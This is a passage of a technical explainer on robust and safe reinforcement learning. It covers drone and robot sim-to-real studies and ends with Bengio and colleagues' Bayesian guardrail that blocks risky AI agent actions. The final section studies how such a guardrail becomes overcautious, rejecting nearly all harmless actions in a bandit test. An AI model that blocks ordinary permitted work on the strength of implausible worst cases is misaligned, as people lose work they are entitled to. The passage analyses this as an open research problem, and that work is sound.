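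Engineers can also set the ranges with automatic domain randomization, an algorithm that widens each range once the controller performs well enough within it. OpenAI used it to train a robot hand that manipulated a Rubik's Cube, according to *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026). The final ranges depend on what the controller can handle, so they may be wider or narrower than the evidence about the real robot justifies.

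Adversarial training comes closer to maximin. In RARL, a second network pushes the robot with forces of limited strength and learns to make the robot's return as low as possible, while the controller learns to withstand the pushes. The second network plays the part of Nature, so the training protects against the worst push only if that network has learned to find it.

Methods that learn from a fixed set of recordings cannot test actions in a simulator. Some fit a world model to the recordings, then adjust it to make the policy perform worse while keeping the model consistent with the data. Others train an ensemble of networks to estimate the value of each action and use the lowest estimate. Both approaches consider a worst case, but the ensemble methods take it over value estimates instead of world models.

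Chenreddy and Delage (2026) show in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* that taking the lowest estimate separately for each action has the same drawback as a rectangular set. Suppose one network's estimates for two actions are 10 and 4, and another's are 4 and 10. The method assigns 4 to both actions and to a coin toss between them, even though the coin toss is worth 7 according to both networks. Chenreddy and Delage instead use sets that keep the estimates for different actions linked.

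### What wider ranges cost a racing drone

In *One Net to Rule Them All*, Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025) measured how the width of the ranges affects small racing drones. They estimated the parameters of a 3-inch and a 5-inch drone from flight data and trained a separate controller for each drone at each of four widths. At a width of 20%, for example, they multiplied each parameter by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2. Controllers earned reward mainly for progress through a course of gates, and a collision subtracted 10 points and ended the run. The table gives the average reward in each drone's own simulator and the reward lost to randomization, as a share of the reward without it. The last column is the average of three real flights.

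| Width | 3-inch, simulated | Price | 5-inch, simulated | Price | 3-inch, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 78.6 | 0 | 99.4 | 0 | 8.1 |
| 10% | 77.6 | 1% | 92.8 | 7% | 59.7 |
| 20% | 69.0 | 12% | 88.3 | 11% | 55.6 |
| 30% | 60.0 | 24% | 74.0 | 25% | 53.6 |

The controller trained without randomization performed best in simulation but failed on the real 3-inch drone, passing only five to seven gates per flight. Training with a randomization width of 10% reduced the simulated reward by about 1%, and the real drone flew the course, passing 38 or 39 gates. Increasing the width to 30% reduced both the simulated and the real reward.

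Wider ranges made the simulator better at predicting real flights. Real flights fell about 18 points short of matching simulated ones at a width of 10%, but only 7 points short at 30%. In simulation, crashes fell from 0.6% of runs to none for the 3-inch drone and from 2.0% to 0.1% for the 5-inch one.

Ferede and colleagues also trained a single controller for both drones, using ranges that covered both drones' parameters. In simulation it scored 64.7 on the 3-inch drone and 76.8 on the 5-inch one, more than the specialists trained at a width of 30%, although most of its ranges were wider. One likely reason is that its ranges linked the errors. The specialists' training included cases where one motor was 30% too strong while another was 30% too weak. In the shared controller's training, the four motors' effects on pitch varied widely but stayed close to each other.

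That link may also have hurt the shared controller. On the real 3-inch drone, the weakest of these four effects was about a quarter below the strongest, a bigger gap than any in its training. The controller crashed in 5.4% of simulated runs with that drone, compared with 1.2% for the better-balanced 5-inch one, and in real flights it scored 49.3, below all the specialists trained with randomization. As with the hospital's factor models, linking the errors preserves performance only if the real errors are linked in the same way.

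### Other robots

*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) gives a general explanation of why randomizing simulators over wide ranges can reduce a controller's performance. The controller may favour actions that are safe in all the simulators, even when it runs on the nominal robot. The paper recommends first measuring the important dynamics as accurately as practical, then randomizing only what remains uncertain.

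Medium-width ranges often work best. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compared narrow, medium and wide ranges for a walking robot. The error in its forward speed was 0.35 metres per second with narrow ranges, 0.20 with medium and 0.27 with wide, while its sideways speed and turning hardly changed.

In *AffordSim* (2026), a robot arm had to put a banana on a plate, with the objects placed anywhere in a 10 cm window. The best controller succeeded in 10% of trials when the training positions did not vary, 30% when they varied over 10 cm, 50% over 20 cm and 40% over 30 cm. Each figure comes from only ten trials, so the drop from 50% to 40% could be chance. The wider ranges also used more demonstrations (2,700 at 30 cm, compared with 300 at 10 cm) to keep the examples equally dense.

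In some tasks, randomization hardly reduces performance. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), controllers trained with and without randomization performed about equally well in simulation, and the ones trained without it were slightly slower. Randomizing the robot's motion at the start of a run helped it discover early in training how to ride forward stably.

Real flights can show how wide the ranges need to be. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the drone that beat three human world champions in Abu Dhabi in 2025. On its fastest lap, the measured forces and motor speeds mostly stayed within 30% of the nominal model but sometimes went beyond that. The team's faster controllers were less reliable than its slower ones, but this comparison doesn't isolate how much speed was given up for reliability, because the controllers also had different rewards.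 The simulator predicted lap times well but not crash rates, since some real crashes came from errors in the drone's camera-based position estimate, which the simulator didn't model accurately. Wider ranges for the motors would not have covered those errors.

### A gambler who may be wrong about the odds

The performance lost by planning for the worst case can be calculated exactly in a simple betting game. A gambler starts with 5 units and wants to reach 10 before going broke. Each bet can be any whole number of units up to the gambler's capital, and it wins with probability p. Dam, Panaganti and colleagues (2025), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning*, used the game to test a planner that searches ahead through simulated futures and values each move by its worst case. The planner assumed that p was 0.6. They tested it with robustness budgets, or radii, of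 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, each at true values of p from 0.2 to 0.8.

With budgets of 0.1 and 0.3, the planner did better when the true p was above 0.6, but its success rate dropped sharply when p was well below 0.6. With budgets of 0.7 and 0.9, its success rate varied less and was higher at low p. Results with a budget of 0.5 fell in between. Dam and colleagues write in their text that the small budgets did better at exactly 0.6, but in their chart's caption that the large ones did, so the measured performance loss from using a large budget was probably small.

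The exact odds for two simple strategies show where such a trade-off comes from:

| True p | Chance of success with one bet of 5 | Chance of success with bets of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | 0.1% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 88% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 99.9% |

Small bets prolong the game, which helps the gambler when the odds are favourable and makes ruin more likely when they are not. Suppose the true p could be anywhere within r of 0.6. While r is below 0.1, the game is favourable even in the worst case, so the robust gambler makes small bets and the performance loss is zero. Once r passes 0.1, the worst case is unfavourable, so the robust gambler stakes everything at once. The performance loss jumps to 28 percentage points and stays there for larger r.

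When p is below one half, no strategy succeeds more often than a single bet of 5. This conflicts with Dam and colleagues' explanation of their results, which is that the ordinary planner stakes everything on one bet and the robust versions do better at low p because they make smaller bets. If the robust versions did win more often at low p, the ordinary planner cannot have been making a single bet of 5.

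Another test of the planner used Frozen Lake, a game in which an agent crosses a slippery grid without falling into a hole. When the planners were given the true chance of slipping, 10%, the ordinary one reached the goal 65% of the time and the best robust one 97%. The robust planner could do better only because the ordinary one had not found the best policy for the nominal model. The ordinary planner reached the goal every time under the same conditions when it used an incorrect model in which the ice was never slippery. Comparisons between trained policies can therefore understate the performance lost to robustness, because the nominal policy may be poorly trained.

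### Seventeen robust algorithms compared

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, compared many of these methods under the same conditions. They tested their library's 17 robust algorithms and 6 standard ones in 273 perturbed settings. In most tests, they trained each policy without the test perturbations, froze it, and then changed something such as gravity, motor strength or the delay before a command takes effect. They scaled the scores so that a random policy gets roughly 0 and an expert roughly 100.

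The largest comparison covered 14 robust and 6 standard algorithms in 220 settings, grouped into four levels of severity. For the simulated walking robots, these levels changed gravity, body shape or motor strength by 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. The robust algorithms scored higher on average at every level, but their lead shrank from 10.3 points at the mildest level to 5.1 at the most severe, and both groups' scores fell markedly. The lead may have shrunk partly because the walking robots' domain randomization covered changes of only 10%, so the three harder levels were outside the training set.

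Part of the lead came from the standard algorithms underlying the robust ones. When Chen and colleagues compared each robust method with its own base algorithm, the average gains were 5.5 and 6.6 points for the two families that learn by interacting with a simulator. For the three families that learn from recordings, the gains ranged from −0.1 to 3.8 points, and two of the three were too small to distinguish from zero. These gains are averages over perturbed settings, so they measure the benefit of robustness but not the performance lost to it.

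The type of error a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it did best. One version of domain randomization, designed for changes in the physics, scored best on those changes but also on delays. ATLA-SA, which trains against an adversary that distorts the robot's observations, scored best on errors in both observations and actions.

Several errors at once lowered performance more than any one of them alone. Chen and colleagues tested a one-legged hopping robot with altered friction, masses and motor strength, along with random pushes, noisy motors and delayed commands. They also tested a robot arm with a combination of errors. On both robots, the strongest algorithm of each kind scored less than half of what it had scored without perturbations. Delays alone reduced the hopper's score by about two thirds, because a late correction makes it fall. In a separate test, a robot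 controlled by a large vision-language model kept 95% of its performance under the largest change in gravity but only 33% when its camera images were blurred. An uncertainty set that covers a wide range of gravity but omits blur would give this robot little protection.

### Learning which simulator is the real one

All these methods train a single fixed controller for many robots, which must compromise if it can't tell them apart. A drone with strong motors, for example, should fly differently from one with weak motors. The usual solution is to give the controller a memory of how the drone responded to its last few commands, so that it can infer which simulator it is in and adjust. In Grand-Clément's coin-tossing example, memory cut the performance loss from 2.37 to 0.45.

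The 3-inch drone lost 24% of its simulated reward at a width of 30%. A controller would cut that loss to about 2% if it flew that cautiously for only the first second of a 12-second run, identified the drone, and then flew as well as the nominal controller.

Memory helps only if the unknown quantities stay the same long enough for the controller to use what it has observed. Domain randomization usually draws the parameters once per run, so early observations are informative about the rest of the run. In a rectangular uncertainty set, errors in different states are unrelated, and memory cannot improve the worst-case guarantee.

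In the drone experiments, Ferede and colleagues gave their controller its recent actions, its recent states or even the drone's true parameters, but none of these clearly improved its reward. Yet in simulation the specialists trained at widths of 0% and 10% got considerably more reward than the shared controller, so a controller given the drone's parameters should have been able to improve. Most likely, the controller did not learn to use the information during training, and Ferede and colleagues suggest training for longer or presenting the parameters differently. ATLA-SA has a 100-step memory and did well in Chen and colleagues' tests. But it also trained for about 5 million steps, compared with 2 million for its base algorithm, so its results don't isolate the effect of memory.

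Engineers can also do some of the identification before they deploy the robot. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* describes SimOpt, a method that runs the real robot and adjusts the distribution of simulators until the simulated movements match the real ones. The controller can then be trained for a narrower range of simulators and lose less performance.

Adaptation can't undo harm that happens before the controller has identified its situation. A driver who suspects ice can test for it with little risk by braking gently at low speed, but one who suspects that a bridge is weak may find out only by crossing it. If the first informative observation is the accident itself, a policy with memory has to be as cautious as one without, and it loses just as much performance.

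A cautious controller may also fail to learn what it needs to know. Bahnam and colleagues point out that complex aerodynamic effects become harder to model at racing speeds, and a controller would learn little about them by flying slowly for the first second. Ghosh and colleagues note that overly aggressive exploration is often unacceptable in the real world, so a system that explores there must perform adequately throughout training, even under the worst-case model. They therefore add up the worst-case shortfall of every policy the system uses during training.

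## Safety limits that must hold in every simulator

The racing drones lost 10 points for a collision, so their controllers could accept a higher risk of crashing if they gained enough speed. Constrained reinforcement learning rules out this trade by limiting a cost that is separate from the reward, such as 1 for every collision. If C(π; P) is the expected discounted sum of these costs under model P, the task is to maximize J(π; P₀) while keeping C(π; P₀) ≤ d, where d is the limit. The robust version, like the driver's 2% rule, requires C(π; P) ≤ d for every model P in the uncertainty set.

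Domain randomization can also include a safety limit, but the limit usually applies only to the average across simulators. Under a limit of 10 collisions, a robot with 2 expected collisions in each of nine simulators and 50 in the tenth would pass, because its average is 6.8.

### A margin for errors in the simulator

A robust limit works much like a stricter nominal limit. To find out how much stricter, As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, bound the gap between simulated and real costs. They show that the real cost is at most

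average simulated cost + γL/(1−γ) × mismatch.

The mismatch is the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real next states, averaged over the situations the policy visits in simulation. L is the most the expected future cost can change when the robot's state shifts by one unit. The factor 1/(1−γ) is again the effective horizon.

Suppose that moving a robot by one metre changes its expected future collisions by at most L = 5, and that the simulator's next positions are off by 1 cm. At γ = 0.99 the margin is 99 × 5 × 0.01, or about 5 collisions, so a policy with at most d − 5 expected collisions in simulation meets the limit d in reality. The margin grows in proportion to the simulator's error, and it can grow with the square of the horizon because L may also be larger when a displaced robot has more time to hit things.

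### How much reward the margin takes

Let V(d) be the highest nominal reward that any policy can earn under the limit d. The Lagrange multiplier λ is the slope of V, the reward lost when the limit tightens by one unit. If a margin m covers the errors for every policy, the price of robustness is at most

V(d) − V(d − m), which is about λm when m is small.

With λ = 2 and a margin of 5, the loss is about 10.

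A delivery robot example shows the effect of larger margins. If the robot drives slowly everywhere, it earns a reward of 40 and has 5 expected collisions. It can also speed up in any of three corridors. Speeding in the first adds 30 to the reward and 5 collisions, in the second 20 and 5, and in the third 20 and 10. The limit is 20 collisions, and the robot can choose to speed on only some of its trips. The table assumes that every policy needs the same margin.

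| Simulator error | Margin | Tightened limit | Best reward | Price | λ for further tightening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 0 | 20 | 100 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 cm | 5 | 15 | 90 | 10 | 4 |
| 2 cm | 10 | 10 | 70 | 30 | 6 |
| 3 cm | 15 | 5 | 40 | 60 | no policy qualifies |

The robot first slows down in the third corridor, where it loses the least reward per collision avoided. Once it has stopped speeding there, it has to slow down in places where it loses more reward per collision avoided, so λ rises.

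This holds for constrained problems in general, provided that policies can be random. If a robot tosses a coin at the start to choose between the best policies for limits of 10 and 20 collisions, its expected number of collisions is at most 15 and its expected reward is the average of the two policies' rewards. The best policy for a limit of 15 must do at least as well. V therefore never falls below a straight line between two of its points, so its slope never decreases as the limit tightens. Multiplying the initial λ by a large margin understates the reward lost to that margin.

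When the error exceeds 3 cm, even a policy of driving slowly everywhere fails the tightened limit. According to As and colleagues, the designer must then improve the simulator or learn safely on the real system. The designer could also let the system refuse to act. But because the margin is only an upper bound, the slow policy might still be safe.

At the other extreme, if the best nominal policy has 12 expected collisions, the limit of 20 doesn't bind and λ is zero. A safety margin of up to 8 collisions then doesn't reduce nominal performance.

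### Protecting the reward as well

Mankowitz and colleagues also studied a version that applies maximin to both the reward and the limit. For the same limit and uncertainty set, this version can never earn more nominal reward than protecting only the limit, because it chooses among the allowed policies by worst-case reward rather than nominal reward.

Suppose two policies meet the safety limit in every model. The first earns a reward of 90 under the nominal model and 60 in its worst model, while the second earns 80 in every model. A designer who protects only the limit against model error would choose the first policy because it earns more under the nominal model. Protecting the reward as well would lead the designer to the second, which earns 10 less under the nominal model but raises the guaranteed reward by 20. For a delivery robot, protecting the reward guards against slow deliveries,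 since the limit already covers collisions.

### Robots with a deadline

In an early study of robust limits, *Trading Safety Versus Performance*, Chow, Pavone and colleagues (2015) simulated teams of simple robots that had to reach target points in a building. Each robot could choose how long to take on each stretch of its route, and it was less likely to break down if it moved slowly. The plan had to maximize the chance of reaching the target while keeping the expected duration below a deadline, which was the protected limit. Robust plans left time for delays by having the robots move faster, which led to more breakdowns.

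Each stretch could take up to 50% longer than planned. As in Bertsimas and Sim's method, a budget capped the total delay. For one robot with a deadline of 237 time units, the results were:

| Budget, as a share of all possible delays | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 0% | 98.5% |
| 0.5% | 88.5% |
| 1% | 82.3% |
| 2.5% | 74.6% |
| 25% | 73.2% |
| 100% | 73.2% |

Most of the loss came from the first 1% of the budget. The total includes delays on every stretch of the map at every speed, but a robot uses only a few of these combinations, so a small share of the total can delay it along much of its route. Once the budget covers the whole route, raising it further has no effect.

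λ also rises in this study as the deadline tightens. With the full budget, every stretch takes 50% longer in the worst case, so a deadline of 237 is equivalent to a nominal deadline of 158. Chow and colleagues also tried deadlines of 175 and 299 with the full budget, which are equivalent to nominal deadlines of 117 and 199. Tightening the nominal deadline from 237 to 199 lowered the success rate by 0.18 percentage points per time unit. The loss per unit was 0.45 points from 199 to 158 and 0.48 points from 158 to 117. Applying the first rate to the whole 79-unit margin would give a loss of 14 points, but the actual loss was 25.

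Limiting expected duration had the side effect that breakdowns helped to meet the deadline, because time stopped counting when a robot broke down, which lowered the average. With a deadline of 175 units, the runs that succeeded took 200.

Sending more robots could make up for the breakdowns. To have an 80% chance of reaching every target at a 25% budget and a deadline of 175, a team needed 69 robots if a planner assigned the targets well and 118 if the robots picked targets at random.

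### RAMU: giving bad outcomes more weight

Chow and colleagues could use a linear program because their map was small and only the travel times were uncertain. Searching for the worst model throughout training is difficult for neural-network controllers. *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Queeney and Benosman, 2023) avoids this search with a method called RAMU.

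RAMU takes each movement recorded in a single training environment and generates five altered versions, in which each coordinate changes by up to 20% more or less than it did. It ranks the versions by their consequences and takes a weighted average, with about 46% of the weight on the worst and about 6% on the best. It does this separately for reward and cost to protect both.

The RAMU experiments used five simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and walking and running with two-legged and four-legged robots. A policy could spend at most 100 of 1,000 steps in unsafe positions or at unsafe speeds. After training, the pole's length or the robot's torso was changed. The rewards and costs below are averages over these changed environments, relative to ordinary constrained training.

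| Training method | Tests within the limit | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary constrained training | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RAMU | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| RAMU with equal weights | 74% | 1.05 | 0.67 |
| Domain randomization of the property changed in the tests | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Domain randomization of a different property | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Adversarial training | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |

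With RAMU, the share of tests that broke the safety limit fell from 49% to 20%. Domain randomization did nearly as well when the engineers knew which property would change, but otherwise it hardly helped.

The 8% gain in reward doesn't mean that the protection increased reward in the nominal model, because most of the tests took place away from that model. Larger alterations made the policies safer but reduced their reward, and Queeney and Benosman chose a size that did not reduce it meaningfully. They also made the safety limits as strict as they could without ordinary constrained training earning less reward than unconstrained training, which they managed on three of the five tasks. These limits had only just begun to bind, so λ was probably low. Under a stricter limit, the same protection could have reduced reward much more.

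RAMU's guarantee is also weaker than a limit that holds in every model. Queeney and Benosman prove that the method protects against the worst reweighting of the altered models within a certain range, so the limit still applies to an average cost across those models. A policy can keep this average within the limit but exceed the limit in the worst model. The guarantee also does not cover a longer torso if its effects differ from those of the altered movements. Both gaps are consistent with the finding that one test in five still broke the limit.

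### SPiDR: a penalty where simulators disagree

SPiDR, a method by As and colleagues, applies pessimism only to the safety limit. At each training step, several simulators with different physical parameters predict the next state from the same state and action. SPiDR multiplies the variance of their predictions by a pessimism weight and adds the result to the cost. The policy must then keep the average penalized cost below the limit d. With eight or more simulators, SPiDR stayed within the limit in all three tasks where As and colleagues varied the number of simulators.

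The margin is therefore largest where the simulators disagree. For a pole balanced on a cart, they disagree most when the pole is nearly upright, because small differences at that point determine which way it falls. A uniform margin would also penalize states that the simulators predict well.

A safety limit still needs a margin even when it must hold across a wide range of simulators. In an example from As and colleagues, one action leads to an unsafe state with probability 55% in every simulator and 60% in reality. Another action leads there with probability 50% in every simulator and 55% in reality. The limit is 55%, and reaching the unsafe state also gives a reward, so the controller picks the first action and breaks the limit in reality. Requiring the limit to hold in every simulator would not prevent this, because all the simulators underestimate the risk by the same amount. SPiDR's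 variance penalty would not reveal this shared error either.

In six simulated tasks with changed test conditions, SPiDR met the limit every time, while ordinary constrained training and domain randomization failed on all six. In one task, driving a race car, the training simulator left out tyre forces and motor details that the test simulator included. Domain randomization still broke the limit after the researchers widened the throttle range from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9.

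The researchers then tested SPiDR on a real remote-controlled race car and on a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. The Go1's safety limit capped the number of time steps in which any joint came too close to the end of its range, because its legs can collide and make it fall. On both machines, domain randomization met the limit in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin in reality, while SPiDR stayed within it in both settings.

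This protection appears to have reduced performance only slightly. The Go1's reward fell by a similar amount between simulation and reality under either method. The real car earned more reward with SPiDR, because the controllers from domain randomization often overshot the target and SPiDR's drove more slowly. The Go1 completed every trial with SPiDR but only 12% with RAMU, falling in the rest. But RAMU had trained in a single environment without domain randomization, so this result doesn't show whether protecting the reward as well hurt its performance.

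On the real car, As and colleagues also tried a uniform margin, tightening the limit to 7.5 and then to zero. Safety costs fell but stayed above the original limit. At zero, the training algorithm failed to find a policy that met the limit even in simulation, so a margin can fail in practice even when some policy could, in theory, still meet the tightened limit.

Their theorem guarantees that the real robot meets the limit if some policy can satisfy the penalized limit and the penalty is at least as large as the margin for the true mismatch. The second condition is hard to check without real data. They prove that the variance can be used in place of the mismatch if reality is close to the average simulator. Their bound still includes an extra term for the remaining difference, which adding more simulators does not remove.

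They recommend starting with a large pessimism weight on the real robot and lowering it until the measured cost is close to the limit. The first run is safe only if the initial weight is large enough, which depends on the engineers' judgement of the simulator. Later runs use real data to recover performance.

Hardware trials can't verify the limit either. Each Go1 policy had ten trials, and even if a policy never fell in ten trials, its fall rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. The trials also covered only one of the environments in which the limit is supposed to hold.

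### Opening a drawer within a limit

Chen and colleagues compared RAMU and SPiDR with three methods that had no safety limit, all built on the same learning algorithm. In one simulated task, a robot arm had to open a drawer with friction, masses, delays and other conditions outside the training ranges. The safety limit allowed a total joint strain of 20 per episode. Domain randomization and SPiDR both opened the drawer in 99.6% of episodes, but SPiDR stayed within the limit in 84% of episodes and domain randomization in none.

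By this measure, the limit did not reduce performance. The arm could evidently open the drawer without straining its joints, but training gave it no incentive to do so unless the designer set a limit. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from robustness, because none of the five methods combined domain randomization with an ordinary limit.

In the other task, a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid robot had to walk. It counted as safe if it stayed upright for 20 seconds while its commands arrived up to 80 milliseconds late. The two policies with the highest performance scores kept it upright in only about a quarter of these episodes. SPiDR balanced performance and safety best across the two tasks, though each result comes from only three training runs per method.

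The 84% figure for the drawer doesn't show whether SPiDR's guarantee held. SPiDR limits the expected cost, so some episodes can exceed the budget while the average stays below it. If nearly every episode must stay within the budget, the designer has to make that the constraint, and a stricter constraint may well reduce performance.

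## A guardrail that consults the most cautious plausible theory

SPiDR enforces a safety limit during training, across simulators that engineers have chosen, but a general-purpose AI agent will meet situations that nobody simulated. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that checks each action just before the agent takes it. The guardrail calculates an upper bound on the probability that the action causes harm, and rejects the action if the bound exceeds a threshold C.

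They explain the idea with a committee whose members each have a theory of the world that fits the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. Suppose nine of ten members put the risk of an action at 1% and the tenth puts it at 90%. The average is 9.9%, so a guardrail that uses the average with a threshold of C = 10% allows the action. If the tenth member is right, the true risk is 90%. A guardrail that uses the highest prediction can't make this mistake, but it lets any one member block an action.

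Some theories are more plausible than others. A Bayesian gives each theory a prior probability before seeing any data, then raises or lowers it according to how well the theory predicted the data. The result is the theory's posterior probability. The difficulty is deciding how implausible a theory must become before the guardrail can ignore it.

### When the data are independent

Suppose first that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. If the true theory has a prior above zero, its posterior then tends to 1 as data accumulate. Bengio and colleagues look for the theory with the largest product of posterior and predicted harm, and use that theory's harm prediction as the bound. Write w and h for its posterior and predicted harm, and w* and h* for those of the true theory. Once the true theory has the highest posterior,

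w*h ≥ wh ≥ w*h*.

The left inequality holds because w* is at least w, and the right one holds because the chosen theory has the largest product. Dividing by w* gives h ≥ h*, so the bound is at least as high as the true risk.

The result doesn't specify how much data this takes. The rule can also be very cautious about safe actions. Suppose an action's true risk is 1 in 100,000 and the true theory's posterior is close to 1. A rival theory that predicts certain harm and has a posterior of 1 in 50,000 has a larger product of posterior and predicted risk, so the guardrail treats the action as certain to cause harm. It will keep doing so until the rival's posterior falls below about 1 in 100,000. This threshold is lower for safer actions, so the guardrail needs more evidence before allowing them.

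### When the agent's own actions shape the data

An agent's observations depend on its earlier choices. If the guardrail blocks an action, the agent never sees what the action does, and the posterior on the true theory may never approach 1. But Bengio and colleagues prove that this posterior is unlikely to fall very far.

Let w be the current posterior on the true theory. Suppose the next observation z has probability p(z) under the true theory and m(z) on average over the posterior. Bayes' rule multiplies w by p(z)/m(z), so 1/w becomes m(z)/(w·p(z)). The expected value of this weights each z by its true probability p(z), which cancels the p(z) in the denominator. The m(z) add up to at most 1, so 1/w does not rise on average. Bengio and colleagues compare 1/w to the price of a stock that nobody can expect to profit from holding. The chance that such a price ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is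 at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior on the true theory never falls below δ times its prior. If the prior is 10%, for example, the posterior has at most a 5% chance of ever falling below 0.5%.

The guardrail can ignore theories with very low posteriors. It ranks the theories from highest to lowest posterior and keeps a theory if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. The guardrail's bound on harm is the highest harm that any of the kept theories predicts. If α is below δ times the prior of the true theory, the bound holds for every action at every time with probability at least 1 − δ.

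Suppose five theories have posteriors of 50%, 30%, 15%, 4% and 1%, and predict harm with probabilities of 1%, 2%, 5%, 40% and 90%. The average prediction, weighted by posterior, is about 4%.

| α | Theories admitted | Bound on the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 3 | 5% |
| 0.02 | 4 | 40% |
| 0.005 | 5 | 90% |

At α = 1, the guardrail uses only the most plausible theory, the nominal model. Lowering α has the same effect as increasing the radius of an uncertainty set. Once a theory is in the set, its posterior no longer matters. With C = 10%, this guardrail allows the action at α = 0.1 and blocks it at α = 0.02.

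The paper also gives a bound that doesn't require the ranking. It multiplies each theory's posterior by the harm that theory predicts, takes the largest result, and divides it by δ times the prior of the true theory. With 1,024 equally likely theories and 90% confidence (δ = 0.1), this is the same as multiplying the largest result by about 10,000, so the bound is usually above 100%, which makes it useless.

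### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a simulated ten-armed slot machine, or bandit. Each arm has ten random yes-or-no features that the agent can see. A hidden list determines which features count toward the reward. An arm's mean reward is the number of its features that count, and each pull adds normal noise with a variance of 1. If a single reward exceeds a limit, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The limit is the expected mean reward of the best arm, about 4.1. The arms with the highest mean rewards are therefore also the most dangerous, as in a business where profit conflicts with safety.

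There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible hidden lists. Each one is a theory, and all are equally likely at first. The agent chooses arms at random but favours those with a high expected reward. An episode lasts at most 25 pulls and ends early if the guardrail rejects every arm. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes at several values of C, with four types of guardrail:

| Guardrail | Estimate of the risk | Result |
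|---|---|---|
| "Cheating" | Risk under the true theory | Almost no deaths at small C, many at C = 0.1 |
| Averaging | Average over the posterior | No deaths at small C, frequent deaths at larger C |
| Largest product | Risk under the theory with the largest product | About as conservative as a set with low α |
| Set, α near 0 | Highest risk in a large set | Few deaths, low reward, almost every action rejected |
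| Set, middling α | Highest risk in a medium set | Similar to averaging |
| Set, α near 1 | Highest risk in a small set | Frequent deaths, few actions rejected |

Even the cheating guardrail allowed many deaths at C = 0.1, because the threshold applies to each pull separately. If all 25 pulls carried a 10% risk, the chance of at least one explosion would be 93%. Keeping that chance below 10% would require a C of about 0.004.

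Raising α increased the agent's reward up to a point, but with C = 0.1 the reward began to fall at high α because early explosions cut off the rewards from later pulls. Some caution therefore increases reward in this game, even though the guardrail's only purpose is to prevent explosions.

The number of theories explains why the guardrail was so conservative at low α. Each theory has a prior of 1/1,024, so 90% confidence requires α below 0.1/1,024, or about 0.0001. A guarantee with any confidence requires α below 1/1,024, and at that level the guardrail starts by consulting all 1,024 theories. For every arm, at least one theory predicts that all the arm's features add to the reward. Under that theory, an arm with five features explodes with probability 81%, compared with an average of 14% over all the theories.

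At C = 0.1, a guardrail that checks every theory allows a first pull only on arms with at most two features. In 57% of episodes, no arm has so few, so the episode ends without a pull. The averaging guardrail allows arms with up to four features and rejects all ten arms in less than 1% of episodes. Pulling an arm with two features also reveals nothing about the other eight features, so the cautious agent collects little of the evidence that would lead its guardrail to allow other arms.

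With α near 1, the guardrail has the opposite problem. Before the first pull, all the theories are tied, and at α = 0.1 the set contains ten of them, chosen arbitrarily. The set could easily omit every theory under which a given arm is dangerous.

The researchers also checked how often the bound was at least as high as the true risk, using an agent that pulled arms at random and never died. At larger values of α, the bound held far more often than the theory guarantees, but this was because of the less dangerous arms. For arms with a true risk of 50%, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated the risk. Guo's calibrated sets had a similar weakness.

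### Why a broader prior blocks more actions

For K equally likely theories, the guarantee requires α to be below δ/K. A broader class therefore requires a lower α, which lets more theories into the set.

This problem is modest where data can distinguish the theories. To remove a false theory, the evidence has to make it about 1/α times less likely than the true one. If each observation doubles the odds against the false theory, this takes 14 observations at α = 0.0001. With a class of theories a million times larger, it takes 34.

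The more serious problem comes from theories that the data cannot distinguish from the truth. For example, a theory might agree with the true one about everything observed so far but predict that one untried action causes a disaster. As long as the guardrail blocks that action, the ratio of the two theories' posteriors stays equal to the ratio of their priors, however much data arrives, and nobody finds out whether the action is disastrous.

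The prior determines how many such exceptions count. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which sets out the research programme that the guardrail belongs to, favours theories that fit the data and are simpler, for instance because they have shorter descriptions. Suppose each extra bit of description halves a theory's prior. If the true theory takes k bits to describe, its prior is about 2⁻ᵏ, and 90% confidence requires α to be below about 2 to the power −(k + 3). An exception that takes b bits to describe makes a theory 2ᵇ times less likely than the truth, so the theory stays in the set unless b is greater than about k + 3. The guardrail therefore has to account for roughly every exception whose description is no longer than a full description of the world. Most of these exceptions would barely change the risk estimate of an averaging guardrail. A 10-bit exception, for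 example, would add at most 0.1 percentage points.

Overcaution is the first of the paper's open problems. Bengio and colleagues ask whether a guardrail can avoid underestimating harm without greatly overestimating it, and whether anyone can bound how much overcaution hampers the agent. Some simple theories may fit even an arbitrarily large dataset and still treat harmless actions as harmful. They suggest using a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour. The agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) hands control to a mentor when optimizing looks risky. Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* also lists "moderate overcautiousness" first among its open questions.

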